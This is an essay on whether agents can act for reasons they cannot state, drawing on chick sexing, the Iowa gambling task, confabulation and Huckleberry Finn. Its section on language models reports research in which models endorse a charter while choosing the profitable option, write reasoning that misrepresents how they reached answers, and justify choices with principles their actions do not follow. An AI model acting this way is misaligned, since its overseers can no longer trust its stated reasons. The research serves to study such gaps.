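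Baines and colleagues also replaced the demonstrations with reinforcement learning, still on cases where the charter and profit agreed. When the models chose without writing out any reasoning, most of the difference between them disappeared, and all of them favoured profit. When a model could reason before choosing, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then picked the profitable crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

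## Acting well without being able to say why

The models that assigned crews to ships could describe and endorse a charter they no longer followed. Feedback can also produce the opposite, a learner that does the right thing but can't say why. Suppose a child leaves a poisonous berry on the bush and only shrugs when its mother asks why. The child may have no representation of the danger and just dislike the taste. It may represent the danger, and avoid the berry because of it, but be unable to put this into words. Or it may know the reason but misunderstand the question. In that case, it might shrug at "Why didn't you eat it?" but answer "She'd be sick" when asked "What would happen if your sister ate it?"

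Different tests separate these cases. If the child also refuses a sweet berry after seeing a similar one make someone ill, it is responding to more than taste. Better questions can then reveal whether the child could already have explained its refusal. A representation that guides the learner's actions but that it can't report is the hardest of the three to establish, because the evidence for it is that no question so far has drawn out an explanation.

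### Sorting chicks

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks on the first day, before they spend money on feeding birds that will never lay. The comb and other obvious differences appear only after about a month. A trained sexer gently squeezes the chick, opens its vent and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, called the bead. Professionals sort up to 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 percent accuracy. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), sexers say that in many cases they just see a male or a female and have no idea how they decide.

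Chick sexers learn this from correction. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five professionals who had trained on live birds while experts checked their decisions. None of them remembered seeing a simple diagram. They estimated that they had taken an average of 2.4 months to reach 95 percent accuracy and 3.3 years, at about a million birds a year, to reach their best. One hatchery in the 1960s paid its sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they lost money if their accuracy was below about 97 percent.

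To find out what the sexers had learned, Biederman watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important region in 18 pictures. The bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Biederman and Shiffrar described this difference on an instruction sheet, which explained where to look and compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon and the pointed female shape to an upside-down pine tree.

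Thirty-six people with no experience first judged the 18 pictures by intuition and got 60.5 percent right. Some of them then studied the sheet for about a minute and scored 84 percent on a second attempt. Sixteen others tried again without the sheet and fell from 59 to 54 percent. The five professionals scored 72 percent on the same pictures. The instructed novices' mistakes also became more like the professionals', with the correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rising from 0.21 to 0.82.

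A minute of reading didn't make the novices as skilled as professionals, though. The pictures deliberately included many rare and difficult types. The professionals weren't used to pictures, and with a live bird they can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. All five misjudged one female whose bead looked convex because of the camera angle. When each type is weighted by how common it is, the instructed novices scored 90 percent and the professionals 84 percent, well below what professionals achieve in a hatchery, where nobody tested the novices.

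The sexers could also explain more than their reputation suggests. They said that they looked for the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". When Carlson saw a sketch of the two shapes, he agreed that the shapes distinguished the sexes. So sexers could confirm part of what they supposedly couldn't say once somebody drew it. The sheet doesn't cover everything they knew, because they also spoke of matching each bird to a "type", and one had heard that there were more than a thousand types for each sex.

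Chick sexers struggle to state the *cue* they use to identify male chicks, but they can easily state the consideration, which is that males lay no eggs. The same distinction matters for moral judgements. Someone may be unable to explain how they recognised a remark as cruel and still be able to say that they objected to it because it was cruel.

### Good and bad decks

The Iowa gambling task is the best-known experiment on choosing well without knowing why. A player takes 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100 of play money, and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a loss. The losses are larger in the $100 decks, so those decks lose an average of $25 per card, while the $50 decks gain an average of $25. The player isn't told how the decks differ and learns only from the wins and losses.

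Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, reported that healthy players began to choose the better decks before they realised which strategy was best. The players also began to sweat slightly before risky choices, as shown by changes in skin conductance. The researchers took this as support for the *somatic marker hypothesis*, the idea that bodily signals of emotion help steer decisions, sometimes without the person's awareness.

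The team interrupted the game after 20 cards, and then after every ten more, to ask players everything they knew about the game and how they felt about it. On average, players expressed a first hunch about the decks around card 50 and a confident view around card 80.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. It asked them to rate each deck, to name the one they would choose if they had to stay with it, and to estimate what it paid. The researchers could then calculate what a player should expect from a deck:

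$$\text{net result per card} = w - \frac{k}{10}\,\ell$$

where $w$ is the win on each card, $k$ the number of losses the player expects in ten cards, and $\ell$ the average loss. Someone who answers $100, five and $250 expects to lose $25 per card and so knows enough to avoid the deck, even if they would never have volunteered these numbers.

No player in the 1997 study, which used open questions, showed even a hunch before card 30. At card 20, 80 percent of players given the questionnaire already gave a good deck their highest rating, and 85 percent named a good deck as the one they would stay with. Players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. One exception mostly chose at random, and another explained her preference well in words but got the numbers wrong.

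The definition of a good choice matters too. Both experiments used a fixed order of cards in which the $100 decks do better at first, so a player who prefers them early is responding correctly to the feedback. Maia and McClelland therefore called a deck good if it had paid well for that player so far. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, add that the crucial 1997 result, a preference for the good decks before any hunch, wasn't statistically significant. Two later replications that used the original questions didn't find even a slight preference at that stage.

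Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, accepted that Maia and McClelland's study undermines the practice of simply asking people what they know. They pointed out that Maia and McClelland hadn't measured skin responses, and they defended the somatic marker hypothesis, which concerns how emotion affects decisions, whether or not people are aware of it.

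When the questionnaire asks players to estimate a deck's average loss, they may work it out from memory on the spot, as Maia and McClelland acknowledge. Their answers show that they had access to enough knowledge to choose well, but not that this knowledge produced their choices. Repeated questions might also change how players think about the decks. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many good cards they took, but with only 20 players in each, the study could have missed a modest effect.

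### How to ask

Newell and Shanks set out four requirements for a test of what people know about their own decisions. The test should be *reliable*, or unaffected by irrelevant influences such as a wish to please the experimenter. It should be *relevant*, with questions about whatever drove the decision. It should also be *immediate*, given before people forget, and *sensitive*, with the same memory cues as the original task.

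Experimenters can easily ask people about knowledge that isn't relevant to how they made their choices. In many experiments on *implicit learning*, people learn from examples that follow a rule, such as strings of letters in which only certain letters may follow others. They then sort new strings fairly well but can't state the rule. Newell and Shanks cite studies in which people had memorised whole strings or picked up small regularities, and judged new strings by their similarity to the old ones. These people didn't have unconscious knowledge of the experimenter's rule, because they had never learned it. They had learned a proxy for it, and might well have answered correctly if asked about the proxy.

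How well experts seem to know their own way of deciding depends partly on how sensitive the test is. People are usually poor at describing how much weight they give to each fact. Among 13 professional stockbrokers, the correlation between the weights they stated and the weights inferred from their decisions was only 0.34. Recognising the weights may be easier. In one study that Newell and Shanks describe, family doctors decided whether to prescribe a drug to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level, and a statistical analysis showed how much weight each doctor gave to each fact. Ten months later, the doctors looked at 12 bar charts of weights, including their own, and chose the three that seemed closest to how they decided. They included their own chart 48 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so some of them could evidently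 recognise a policy that they might have had trouble describing.

Some of the knowledge that guides people's judgement may still be hard for them to describe. In two earlier studies with the same kind of test, the weights that researchers calculated from people's decisions almost always predicted their further decisions better than the weights people stated. This is some of the better evidence for such knowledge, but it isn't conclusive, because people state their weights once, while the calculation draws on dozens of decisions and so contains less noise.

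People can also look unaware because a study has too few participants to detect their awareness. In *contextual cuing*, people search displays for a target and gradually find it faster in arrangements that repeat. Afterwards they usually seem unable to say which arrangements they have seen before. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, reviewed 73 such studies, with 181 tests of awareness. *Regressive research* recounts that Vadillo and colleagues pooled 67 experiments that had each found no significant awareness, and the combined data did show some. The effect was small, at 0.16 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.22), and the average test had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting awareness. By the standard formula, an experiment would need about 300 participants to have an 80 percent chance of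 detecting an effect of that size.

Some researchers try to get around this by analysing only the participants who failed the awareness test. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* objects that the test would then have to be a nearly perfect measure of what each person knows. The best estimate of someone's true score depends on how reliable the test is:

$$\hat{T} = M + r\,(X - M)$$

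Here $X$ is the person's score, $M$ is the group's average and $r$ is the reliability, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure. Suppose guessing gives 50 percent, the group averages 56 percent and the reliability is 0.2. Participants who scored exactly 50 percent then have an expected true score of 54.8 percent, so the "unaware" group knows nearly as much as everybody else. Low reliability is common. *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* cites an analysis of 18 experiments in which the reliability of the awareness measure exceeded 0.7 in only four and was negative or near zero in nine.

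*Regressive research* takes the pooled result to suggest that learning in these experiments was conscious after all. That conclusion goes beyond the data, because a small average effect could come from a few people who noticed the repetition while the rest learned without noticing. *Increasing power for detecting awareness* proposes tests that are better at finding a few aware people in a sample, but finding them wouldn't show that the others were aware.

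Nobody can say confidently how often feedback produces skill that its owner can't explain. In *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), a group of 32 researchers with different theoretical views, report no widespread agreement on how much the mind does unconsciously. Their recommendations mainly cover things that people don't consciously perceive, and leave out cases in which people see things such as cards or letters clearly but don't know how these affect them. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips expects the disagreement to persist even if everybody adopts the recommendations, because it stems from the field's theoretical foundations.

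### Reasons that people make up

People who do give a reason may give the wrong one. Psychologists call this *confabulation* when the speaker believes the reason. In a 1970s experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that its position had influenced them.

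Newell and Shanks defend the shoppers' explanation of their choice. People usually inspected the stockings from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the new pair whenever it seemed no worse, they would end up with the last one. Their decision would then have depended on judgements of quality, and position would have mattered only because it set the order. To show that the shoppers were wrong about their reasons, the researchers would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs in this way.

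Nisbett and Wilson also claimed that people rarely explain their own behaviour better than an outside observer could, and that we therefore need not assume they have special access to its causes. Researchers can test this by comparing people's explanations with observers' guesses, since explanations that draw on private knowledge should be more accurate. Newell and Shanks cite several later studies in which people's own explanations were more accurate than observers' guesses.

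In a related phenomenon called *moral dumbfounding*, people hold on to a moral verdict after giving up every reason they offered for it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues made it famous with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and with contraception, and come to no harm. Many people call this wrong and mention birth defects or emotional damage. When the interviewer reminds them that the story rules these out, some say they can't explain it but know it's wrong.

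Critics reply that people may not believe the story. Someone who expects such an encounter to do damage has a reason to condemn it, which the interviewer has merely told them to ignore. The risk may also count against the act even though it turned out well, just as it counts against driving drunk even when the driver gets home safely. And a verdict can be sound even if the person who reaches it has no good argument for it. The cook who lets cassava pulp stand for two days might be just as dumbfounded if an interviewer pressed her about it, and she would be right to go on doing it.

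In the gambling task, some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes worked out which decks were bad and could say so, but kept choosing them. Bechara and colleagues think these patients lack the emotional signal that normally turns such knowledge into action. Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients have trouble unlearning that the $100 decks did well at first. On either account, the patients' words would mislead someone trying to predict their choices.

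### What language models report about themselves

Language models make some of these questions easier to test, because researchers know what training they added and can change it. For example, they can train a model to always choose the riskier of two bets, without ever mentioning risk, and then ask it whether it is cautious or bold. *Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can describe a policy they have learned from training data that never states it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) calls this ability behavioural self-awareness.

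A model trained on risky choices might correctly describe itself as "bold" only because the training made such words more likely in general, without having any information about itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, used a version of the observer test. They trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. Both results suggest that the models used information about themselves that wasn't in the shared data.

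Baines and colleagues' ship-crewing models are a less encouraging case, since they endorsed a charter that they no longer followed. The difference may be due to training. Binder and colleagues rewarded their model for accurately predicting its own behaviour, whereas the ship-crewing models had no such training and could take their answer from the documents about the charter. A model's description of its own values may therefore be more reliable if such descriptions were checked against its behaviour during training.

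Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't always show why they gave the answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of this problem. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that such explanations can misrepresent what caused the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues found that even two models built for reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, routinely wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they had reached their answers.

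One way to test this is to add a hint to the prompt and see whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The stocking experiment suggests some caution in interpreting the result. A hint may lead a model to consider an answer that it then accepts on good grounds, in which case its reasoning is incomplete but not false. If the model would have rejected the same grounds without the hint, the explanation is misleading. A single omission doesn't show which of these happened, or whether the model could have mentioned the hint if asked.

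Feedback can make the problem worse because raters can't see what happened inside the network. They reward the explanations that convince them, which will make explanations more accurate only if accurate ones happen to be more convincing.

### Moral ventriloquism

Kasat and colleagues think that something like this has happened with moral reasoning. They gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models:

- Qwen3-235B (Thinking), Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B Coder
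- Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku
- DeepSeek V3.1 and DeepSeek R1
- GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B
- Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B
- Ministral 8B

In one of the dilemmas, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Other language models sorted more than 600 answers into the six stages of moral development that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg proposed. The stages run from fear of punishment and self-interest (1 and 2) through social expectations and rules (3 and 4) to abstract principles (5 and 6). The table compares the results with typical figures for people, in percent.

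| Stage | Models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 | 55 | 15 |
| 6 | 31 | 5 |

Even the smallest model, Ministral 8B, mostly argued from abstract principles. Asking the models to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. Kasat and colleagues also found that some models chose actions that fitted a lower stage than their justifications. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers call the overall pattern *moral ventriloquism*, meaning that training has taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that such talk reflects in people.

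The high scores alone are weak evidence for this. Models learn from text that contains a great deal of moral philosophy, and there is no obvious reason they must go through the stages of childhood first. A chess program can play well without ever making a beginner's mistakes. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages also resemble the ideals that companies train models to express, so the scoring partly measures what the training aimed at. They present ventriloquism as a hypothesis that would need evidence from inside the networks.

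They also interpret the models' similar stage scores on all six dilemmas as a sign that the models aren't reasoning about the particular problem. But two answers that both appeal to principles can get the same stage label even if they use different principles to reach different conclusions.

A mismatch between reasons and choices would be more informative, but it is hard to assign a stage to a choice because Kohlberg's stages describe arguments. People can defend either choice in the Heinz dilemma with a high-stage argument. For example, someone might say that Heinz should obey the law because a fair legal order protects everyone's rights equally. A judge who associates obeying the law with stage 4 would count this as a mismatch, although the choice follows from the reason. For most of the models, stated reasons and choices were broadly consistent anyway.

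Kasat and colleagues suggest testing models on pairs of dilemmas in which the impressive-sounding answer conflicts with the right action. A simpler test is to change a fact on which the model's stated reason depends. Suppose a model's answer is that Heinz may steal the drug because nothing else can save his wife. The researcher can then add that a nearby hospital gives the drug away. If the model acts on its stated reason, it should now direct Heinz to the hospital. Baines and colleagues' price test worked in much the same way.

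## Whether acting on a reason one cannot state is having that reason

Changing a fact in the Heinz dilemma can show whether a person's answer depends on that fact, but not whether the fact is the person's own reason for the answer. The same question arises about a toddler who has stopped hitting but can't yet say why hitting is wrong.

### Four relations to a reason

Suppose that a soup contains peanuts and that Anna, a dinner guest, has a dangerous peanut allergy.

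- *There is a reason* for Anna to leave the soup, even if nobody at the table knows what is in it.
- Anna *has* the reason when it is available to her, for example because the cook mentions the peanuts.
- Anna acts *in accordance with* the reason if she leaves the soup, whatever her motive. She may just dislike soup.
- Anna acts *for* the reason if she leaves the soup because of the peanuts.

Anna can have a reason to leave the soup, and leave it, without acting for that reason. She may have heard that it contains peanuts but leave it because it smells burnt. On most views, people can act only for reasons they have, so if they sometimes act for reasons they can't state, they also have reasons they can't state. The dispute is therefore mainly about what it takes to act for a reason.

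### The case for an articulation requirement

The argument that people must be able to state the reasons they act for has three premises:

1. Acting for a reason means taking some fact to count in favour of the act.
2. Taking a fact to count in favour of an act means judging that it does.
3. Anyone who makes a judgement can state it.

If all three are true, anyone who acts for a reason can state it.

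The first premise separates reasons from mere causes. A loud bang may make Anna drop her spoon, but she doesn't drop it for a reason, because the bang doesn't seem to her to count in favour of dropping it. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends something like the first two premises. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and that the impulse gives them a reason only if they endorse it on reflection.

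Elizabeth Anscombe tied action to speech more directly in *Intention* (1957). She held that an action is intentional if a "Why?" question that asks for a reason applies to it. The question doesn't apply if the person sincerely replies "I didn't know I was doing that", but it does apply if the reply is "for no particular reason", so on her account not every intentional action is done for a reason. She also allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention that it can't put into words. Her account supports the third premise for people who can talk, but it gives little support for denying reasons to creatures that can't.

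The requirement comes in stronger and weaker forms. Harman (2007), in *Discussion of Nomy Arpaly’s Unprincipled Virtue*, describes as common the strong view that people act on a reason only if they put it into words to themselves and have it in mind as they act. This can't be right, because a driver who brakes for a child in the road has no time to tell herself why. In a weaker form, people only need to be able to explain themselves afterwards. Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, gives the example of Dez, a teacher who has let one failing student do extra work and then gets the same request from another. At first Dez has to work out that refusing would be unfair. After some years she sees it at once, but she could still explain it if asked.

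Whether a person "could" state her reasons can depend on her competence or her opportunity. A gagged person has the competence and lacks only the opportunity. Aphasia, a loss of language through brain damage, sometimes takes away the competence as well. As Cullity points out in *Stupid Goodness*, people with aphasia may still understand and follow instructions, so they respond to reasons they can't describe. A defender of the requirement could reply that these patients still judge silently, but then a judgement no longer has to be something the person can state, and the third premise fails.

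### Huck and the grocer

The best-known case against the requirement comes from the moral philosopher Nomy Arpaly. She uses Kant's example of a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. Arpaly argues in *Moral Worth* that his fairness seems accidental because what attracts him to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them fair. Unreliability can't be the explanation, since his fairness would still seem accidental if an invisible hand made the pursuit of profit lead to right actions every time. Similarly, it's an accident that someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a great novel.

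She proposes that people deserve credit for a right action if they do it for the reasons that make it right, even when they don't know that these are the reasons. Her example is Huckleberry Finn, from Mark Twain's 1884 novel, a white boy who travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters, he finds he can't do it. He tells them the man on the raft is white, and afterwards blames himself for being weak.

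On Arpaly's reading, Huck's weeks on the raft have repeatedly shown him that Jim is a person like himself, although Huck never consciously draws this conclusion. Huck protects Jim because Jim is a person, which is also what makes protecting him right, so Huck deserves credit. Arpaly calls this *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's own best judgement, and in inverse akrasia the action is better than the judgement. In her view, Huck would deserve no credit if he had acted from a mere reflex, like the soft spot people have for animals with big eyes.

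The opposite case is Ron, an extremist who thinks killing people is wrong only when they are fellow Jews. He would like to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. Ron can state his reason and sincerely endorses it, but her being Jewish isn't what makes killing her wrong, so his restraint seems as accidental as the grocer's fairness.

### Caring about what is right

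Ron wants to do whatever is right, which philosophers call caring about morality *de dicto*. On Arpaly's reading, Huck cares about morality *de re*, which means that he cares about something that in fact makes actions right, whether or not he thinks of it that way.

A later paper by Arpaly, also called *Moral Worth*, offers a test for telling de dicto from de re moral concern. Two people, Diana and Deirdre, have always rightly refused to do a certain thing. A clever teacher then convinces both that morality requires it. Diana, whose concern is de dicto, starts doing it. Deirdre, whose concern is de re, still refuses, even if she thinks this makes her immoral. Feedback can produce either kind of concern. It can teach a child to do whatever its parents call right or to mind its sister's pain, and only a child who has learned the first will change when its parents change their minds.

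Kantians usually side with Diana. Arpaly quotes Barbara Herman, who holds that an action has moral worth only if the agent's interest in acting rightly makes it no accident that the action is right. Huck has no such interest in what he does. Both sides deny moral worth to actions that are right only by accident, but they disagree about what connection between the agent's motive and the action's rightness makes it more than an accident.

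Arpaly argues that it is inconsistent to give credit for both kinds of concern. If the will to do right earns credit, then someone who does wrong out of a sincere will to do right shouldn't be blamed, so honest moral error must be an excuse. Honest factual error is also an excuse, and it can remove credit as well as blame. Eve isn't to blame if she gives Sasha poison honestly believing it's a vitamin, and she gets no credit for helping him if she gives him a vitamin believing it's poison. By the same pattern, if honestly believing that a wrong action is right removes blame, then honestly believing that a right action is wrong removes credit, so Huck gets none.

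Anyone who credits Huck must therefore be willing to blame a man who returned a fugitive to slavery from a sincere sense of duty, or explain why moral error should cancel blame but not credit. The second option isn't absurd, since people often require more to blame someone than to think well of them. But it needs an argument, because factual error affects blame and credit alike.

### How much of the reason has to move the agent

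Harman raises a different problem for Arpaly. Olivia has a cookie she doesn't want and gives it to Annabelle because it will make Annabelle happy. Trudy does the same, but she is obsessed with Annabelle's happiness and would pursue it even if other people got hurt. Olivia seems to deserve some credit and Trudy none, although both gave away the cookie because it would make Annabelle happy.

The difference seems to be that Olivia also cares whether anyone gets hurt, which is part of what makes giving the cookie away right. But a complete explanation of why it's right would be very long. It would include the facts that the gift leaves nobody worse off, that it breaks no promise, and so on. If agents had to respond to all of it, nobody would ever deserve credit. Harman considers a compromise, on which Olivia responds to two facts, that the gift makes Annabelle happy and that there is no reason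 against it. This works for Olivia but not for Huck, because there are reasons against hiding Jim, such as the law, and Huck is surely not responding to the full balance of reasons on both sides.

Ordinary feedback would rarely separate Olivia from Trudy, since both would earn the same praise for giving away the cookie.

### Doubts about Huck

Aristotle's account of virtue suggests that Huck is blameless but not praiseworthy. A virtuous person knows what they are doing, chooses it for its own sake, and acts from a settled character. Huck finds himself unable to betray Jim, but he doesn't choose to protect him. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, Holton contrasts Huck with Aristotle's example of Neoptolemus, a young Greek warrior who tricks a man out of his bow and then gives it back. According to Holton, Aristotle praises Neoptolemus because he deliberately chose honour. Kant similarly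 thought that some good motives deserve praise and encouragement but not esteem.

Arpaly would reply that people do admire Huck, and that he has done nothing to train his feelings, so they must admire his responsiveness itself. But an Aristotelian can accept that Jim's personhood moved Huck and still withhold praise. Cullity allows for such a position, using a scene from *Paradise Lost* in which Eve's innocence strikes Satan speechless and he briefly forgets his plan to corrupt her. Milton calls him "stupidly good". Cullity holds that Satan is responding to real reasons to admire Eve, and that his state is admirable in the way a melodious voice is, but that he earns no praise for it because he did nothing to bring it about. The Aristotelian objection therefore counts against praising Huck but does not support the articulation requirement.

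Holton doubts that Huck was as ignorant as Arpaly supposes. He compares her reading to blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they say they can't see. *Moral blindsight* would be acting for a moral reason without being aware of it. Some evidence against it comes from Twain, who revised the episode for a reading tour in 1895 and had Huck say that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If that was Huck's state of mind, he no longer had a judgement to act against. Twain described the scene as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience".

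Holton also argues more generally that someone who regularly acts for good reasons will probably notice, because people can observe their own behaviour and like to think well of themselves. He adds that sympathy not only moves people to help but tends to make them believe they ought to, much as seeing something tends to make them believe it's there. He accepts that moral blindsight is possible but thinks it must be rare, and he argues that the other standard examples, such as Oskar Schindler, fail too.

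Holton rejects a stronger argument from Zoë Johnson King, who holds that people do something only by accident if they have no idea that they are doing it. His counterexample is riding a bicycle. To turn left, a cyclist first briefly turns the handlebars to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists have no idea that they do this, but they don't do it by accident, because they have learned it and do it reliably when they need to. Holton thinks Huck is unlike the cyclist, since Huck can hardly fail to notice that he is protecting Jim.

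Holton's doubts concern people who don't know *that* they are acting rightly. They don't apply to people who know this but can't say *why*, and Twain was once such a person. When he was ten, he saw a man kill an enslaved man with a lump of iron ore for doing something awkwardly. Twain believed the killer was within his rights, but he later wrote that the killing seemed "somehow wrong", though he couldn't have explained why. Cases like this, in which someone can state the verdict but not the reason for it, are enough to challenge the articulation requirement, and they're presumably far more common than moral blindsight.

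Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects that Arpaly does not account for the last part of the novel, in which Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer turn Jim's rescue from a locked cabin into a three-week game. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill the cabin with rats and snakes. Huck is pleased with how well the candlestick works. He later concludes that Jim is "white inside", which makes Jim an exception and leaves Huck's racism intact.

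Clarke suggests that when Huck lied to the slave hunters, he may have sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than enslaved people usually got. This explains the lie as well as Arpaly's hypothesis does, but by her standard Huck would then deserve no credit for it. Both hypotheses fit the same act, just as two values can fit the same feedback, so we need other cases to choose between them. Clarke points out that Huck later meets about a dozen other enslaved people and shows no particular concern for any of them. Arpaly could reply that people often respond to someone's humanity only up close, and that Huck lost sight of Jim's humanity under Tom's influence.

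Clarke concludes from the novel that people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome bad assumptions. After the encounter with the hunters, Huck decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and to do "whichever come handiest at the time". When Tom turns up with his game, going along with it is the handy thing to do. Someone who can tell himself that Jim is a person, and that persons shouldn't be slaves, can at least notice that the same holds for everyone else on the plantation. This is a good argument for learning to state one's reasons, but it doesn't show that Huck had no reason for what he did on the river.

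Cullity describes two further benefits of being able to explain oneself. First, it lets people give the explanations they owe to those they affect. If you block your neighbour's driveway in an emergency, then apologise and offer compensation but don't say why you did it, you have still failed to treat her with respect. Second, putting reasons into words helps to check them. Irrelevant influences often sway moral judgements, so a person who can't say what they are getting right has less reason to be confident that they are getting it right.

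### Responding without words

If acting for a reason doesn't require a judgement that one can state, it must still require more than a reflex. Cullity begins with ordinary cases in which people respond to reasons better than they can describe them:

- People recognise a face without being able to list the features that identify it.
- They sense that a building is unsafe, or find the remark that will end an awkward silence, and can't say what tipped them off.
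- The painter Turner scratched and scrubbed at a picture until it came right, but he was famously bad at explaining his work.
- People love and admire others for qualities that they may never have named.

All four have moral versions. For example, a child whose parents have told it off for breaking someone's toy out of spite may see that tearing up someone's drawing is wrong in the same way, even before it has a word for spite.

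An obvious objection is that this may be mere reacting, whereas acting for a reason means treating it *as* a reason. Cullity answers with three conditions. Let $p$ be the property that gives you a reason to respond in way $R$. Your response is a response to that reason if:

- you are sensitive to $p$, directly or indirectly;
- because of this sensitivity, the situation seems to you to contain a reason for $R$, or you believe that it does;
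- these two states now cause your response in the right way, so that you would adjust what you do to make sure that it really is $R$.

The third condition rules out lucky accidents. Suppose a man sees from his car that an assassin is threatening his uncle. The thought of having to save his uncle makes him shake so badly that he loses control of the car and runs the assassin over. The reason caused the result, but the man wasn't directing his actions towards it. Huck was doing so when the hunters wanted to inspect the raft and he kept them away by hinting that his father was on board with smallpox.

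The second condition keeps a weakened form of the argument's first premise and drops the other, that taking a fact as a reason requires a judgement. Huck can believe that he ought to turn Jim in while the situation still seems to call for helping him, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. But Cullity leaves open what it is for a situation to *seem* to contain a reason. He is also willing to let people reserve the phrase "responding to a reason" for cases that involve belief, if they prefer.

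Coetsee tries to fill this gap by appealing to feeling. Juliet sees her cousin punch a man called Benvolio and tries to stop him because Benvolio is in pain. She can't explain why, except to say that she must be soft. Another cousin, Silas, also tries to stop the fight, but only because he has an odd fixation on pain and wants to end it the way somebody else might want to pop every purple balloon. Benvolio's pain moves both of them, and neither has a theory about it. Coetsee thinks that Juliet appreciates the pain as a moral reason and Silas doesn't, because only Juliet feels it as a demand with authority over her.

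The feeling Coetsee has in mind has authority, unlike a claustrophobic child's compulsive feeling that the door *must* open. It is closer to what Jasmine, a young jazz pianist who knows no music theory, feels when the band plays a G-seventh chord in a certain way. She hears the chord as calling for a particular move to C-major-seventh. She appreciates a musical reason without having the concept of one, and Huck may appreciate Jim's personhood in the same way.

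Coetsee claims that even a Silas who behaved exactly like Juliet would lack her reason if other people's pain merely made him itch. This is the least convincing part of the argument. If an itch is what moves Silas, he should be just as willing to take a pill that cures it as to help Benvolio. If he refuses the pill and insists on helping Benvolio, it's hard to see why we should call his motive an itch. The example works only if Silas's feeling could differ from Juliet's while they made all the same choices, which many philosophers of mind would deny.

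A different approach requires a skill instead of a judgement. Errol Lord, in *The Importance of Being Rational* (2018), holds roughly that someone possesses a reason if they have access to the relevant fact and are in a position to exercise knowledge of *how to use* it as a reason for the act. A doctor and a patient may see the same rash, but only the doctor knows how to use it as a reason to prescribe an antibiotic. Someone can have this kind of knowledge without being able to explain it, as with knowing how to ride a bicycle. The skill can also be partial. If Huck could use Jim's personhood as a reason on the river but not in Tom's company, his grasp of that reason was incomplete. That seems to describe the boy in the novel better than saying he simply had the reason or lacked it.

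### Reasons that belong to the process

Some behaviour has a good reason that nobody has in mind. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the reason is that it will then get all the food, but the chick doesn't know this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such a reason a *free-floating rationale*. It explains why natural selection preserved the behaviour, and it did so long before any biologist worked it out. The reason doesn't belong to the chick in the way Anna's reason belongs to her, and it doesn't belong to natural selection, which has no mind.

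Dennett's idea allows for a great deal of intelligent-looking behaviour without understanding. It also raises the question whether training by feedback produces anything more. Fred Dretske argued that learning can do so, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and later work. Consider a bird that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits:

1. When the bird sees a monarch, some state in its brain responds to the orange and black pattern. The state *indicates* the pattern, as smoke indicates fire.
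2. At first the state has no particular effect on whether the bird eats the butterfly.
3. After the bird has been sick, learning connects the state to avoidance.
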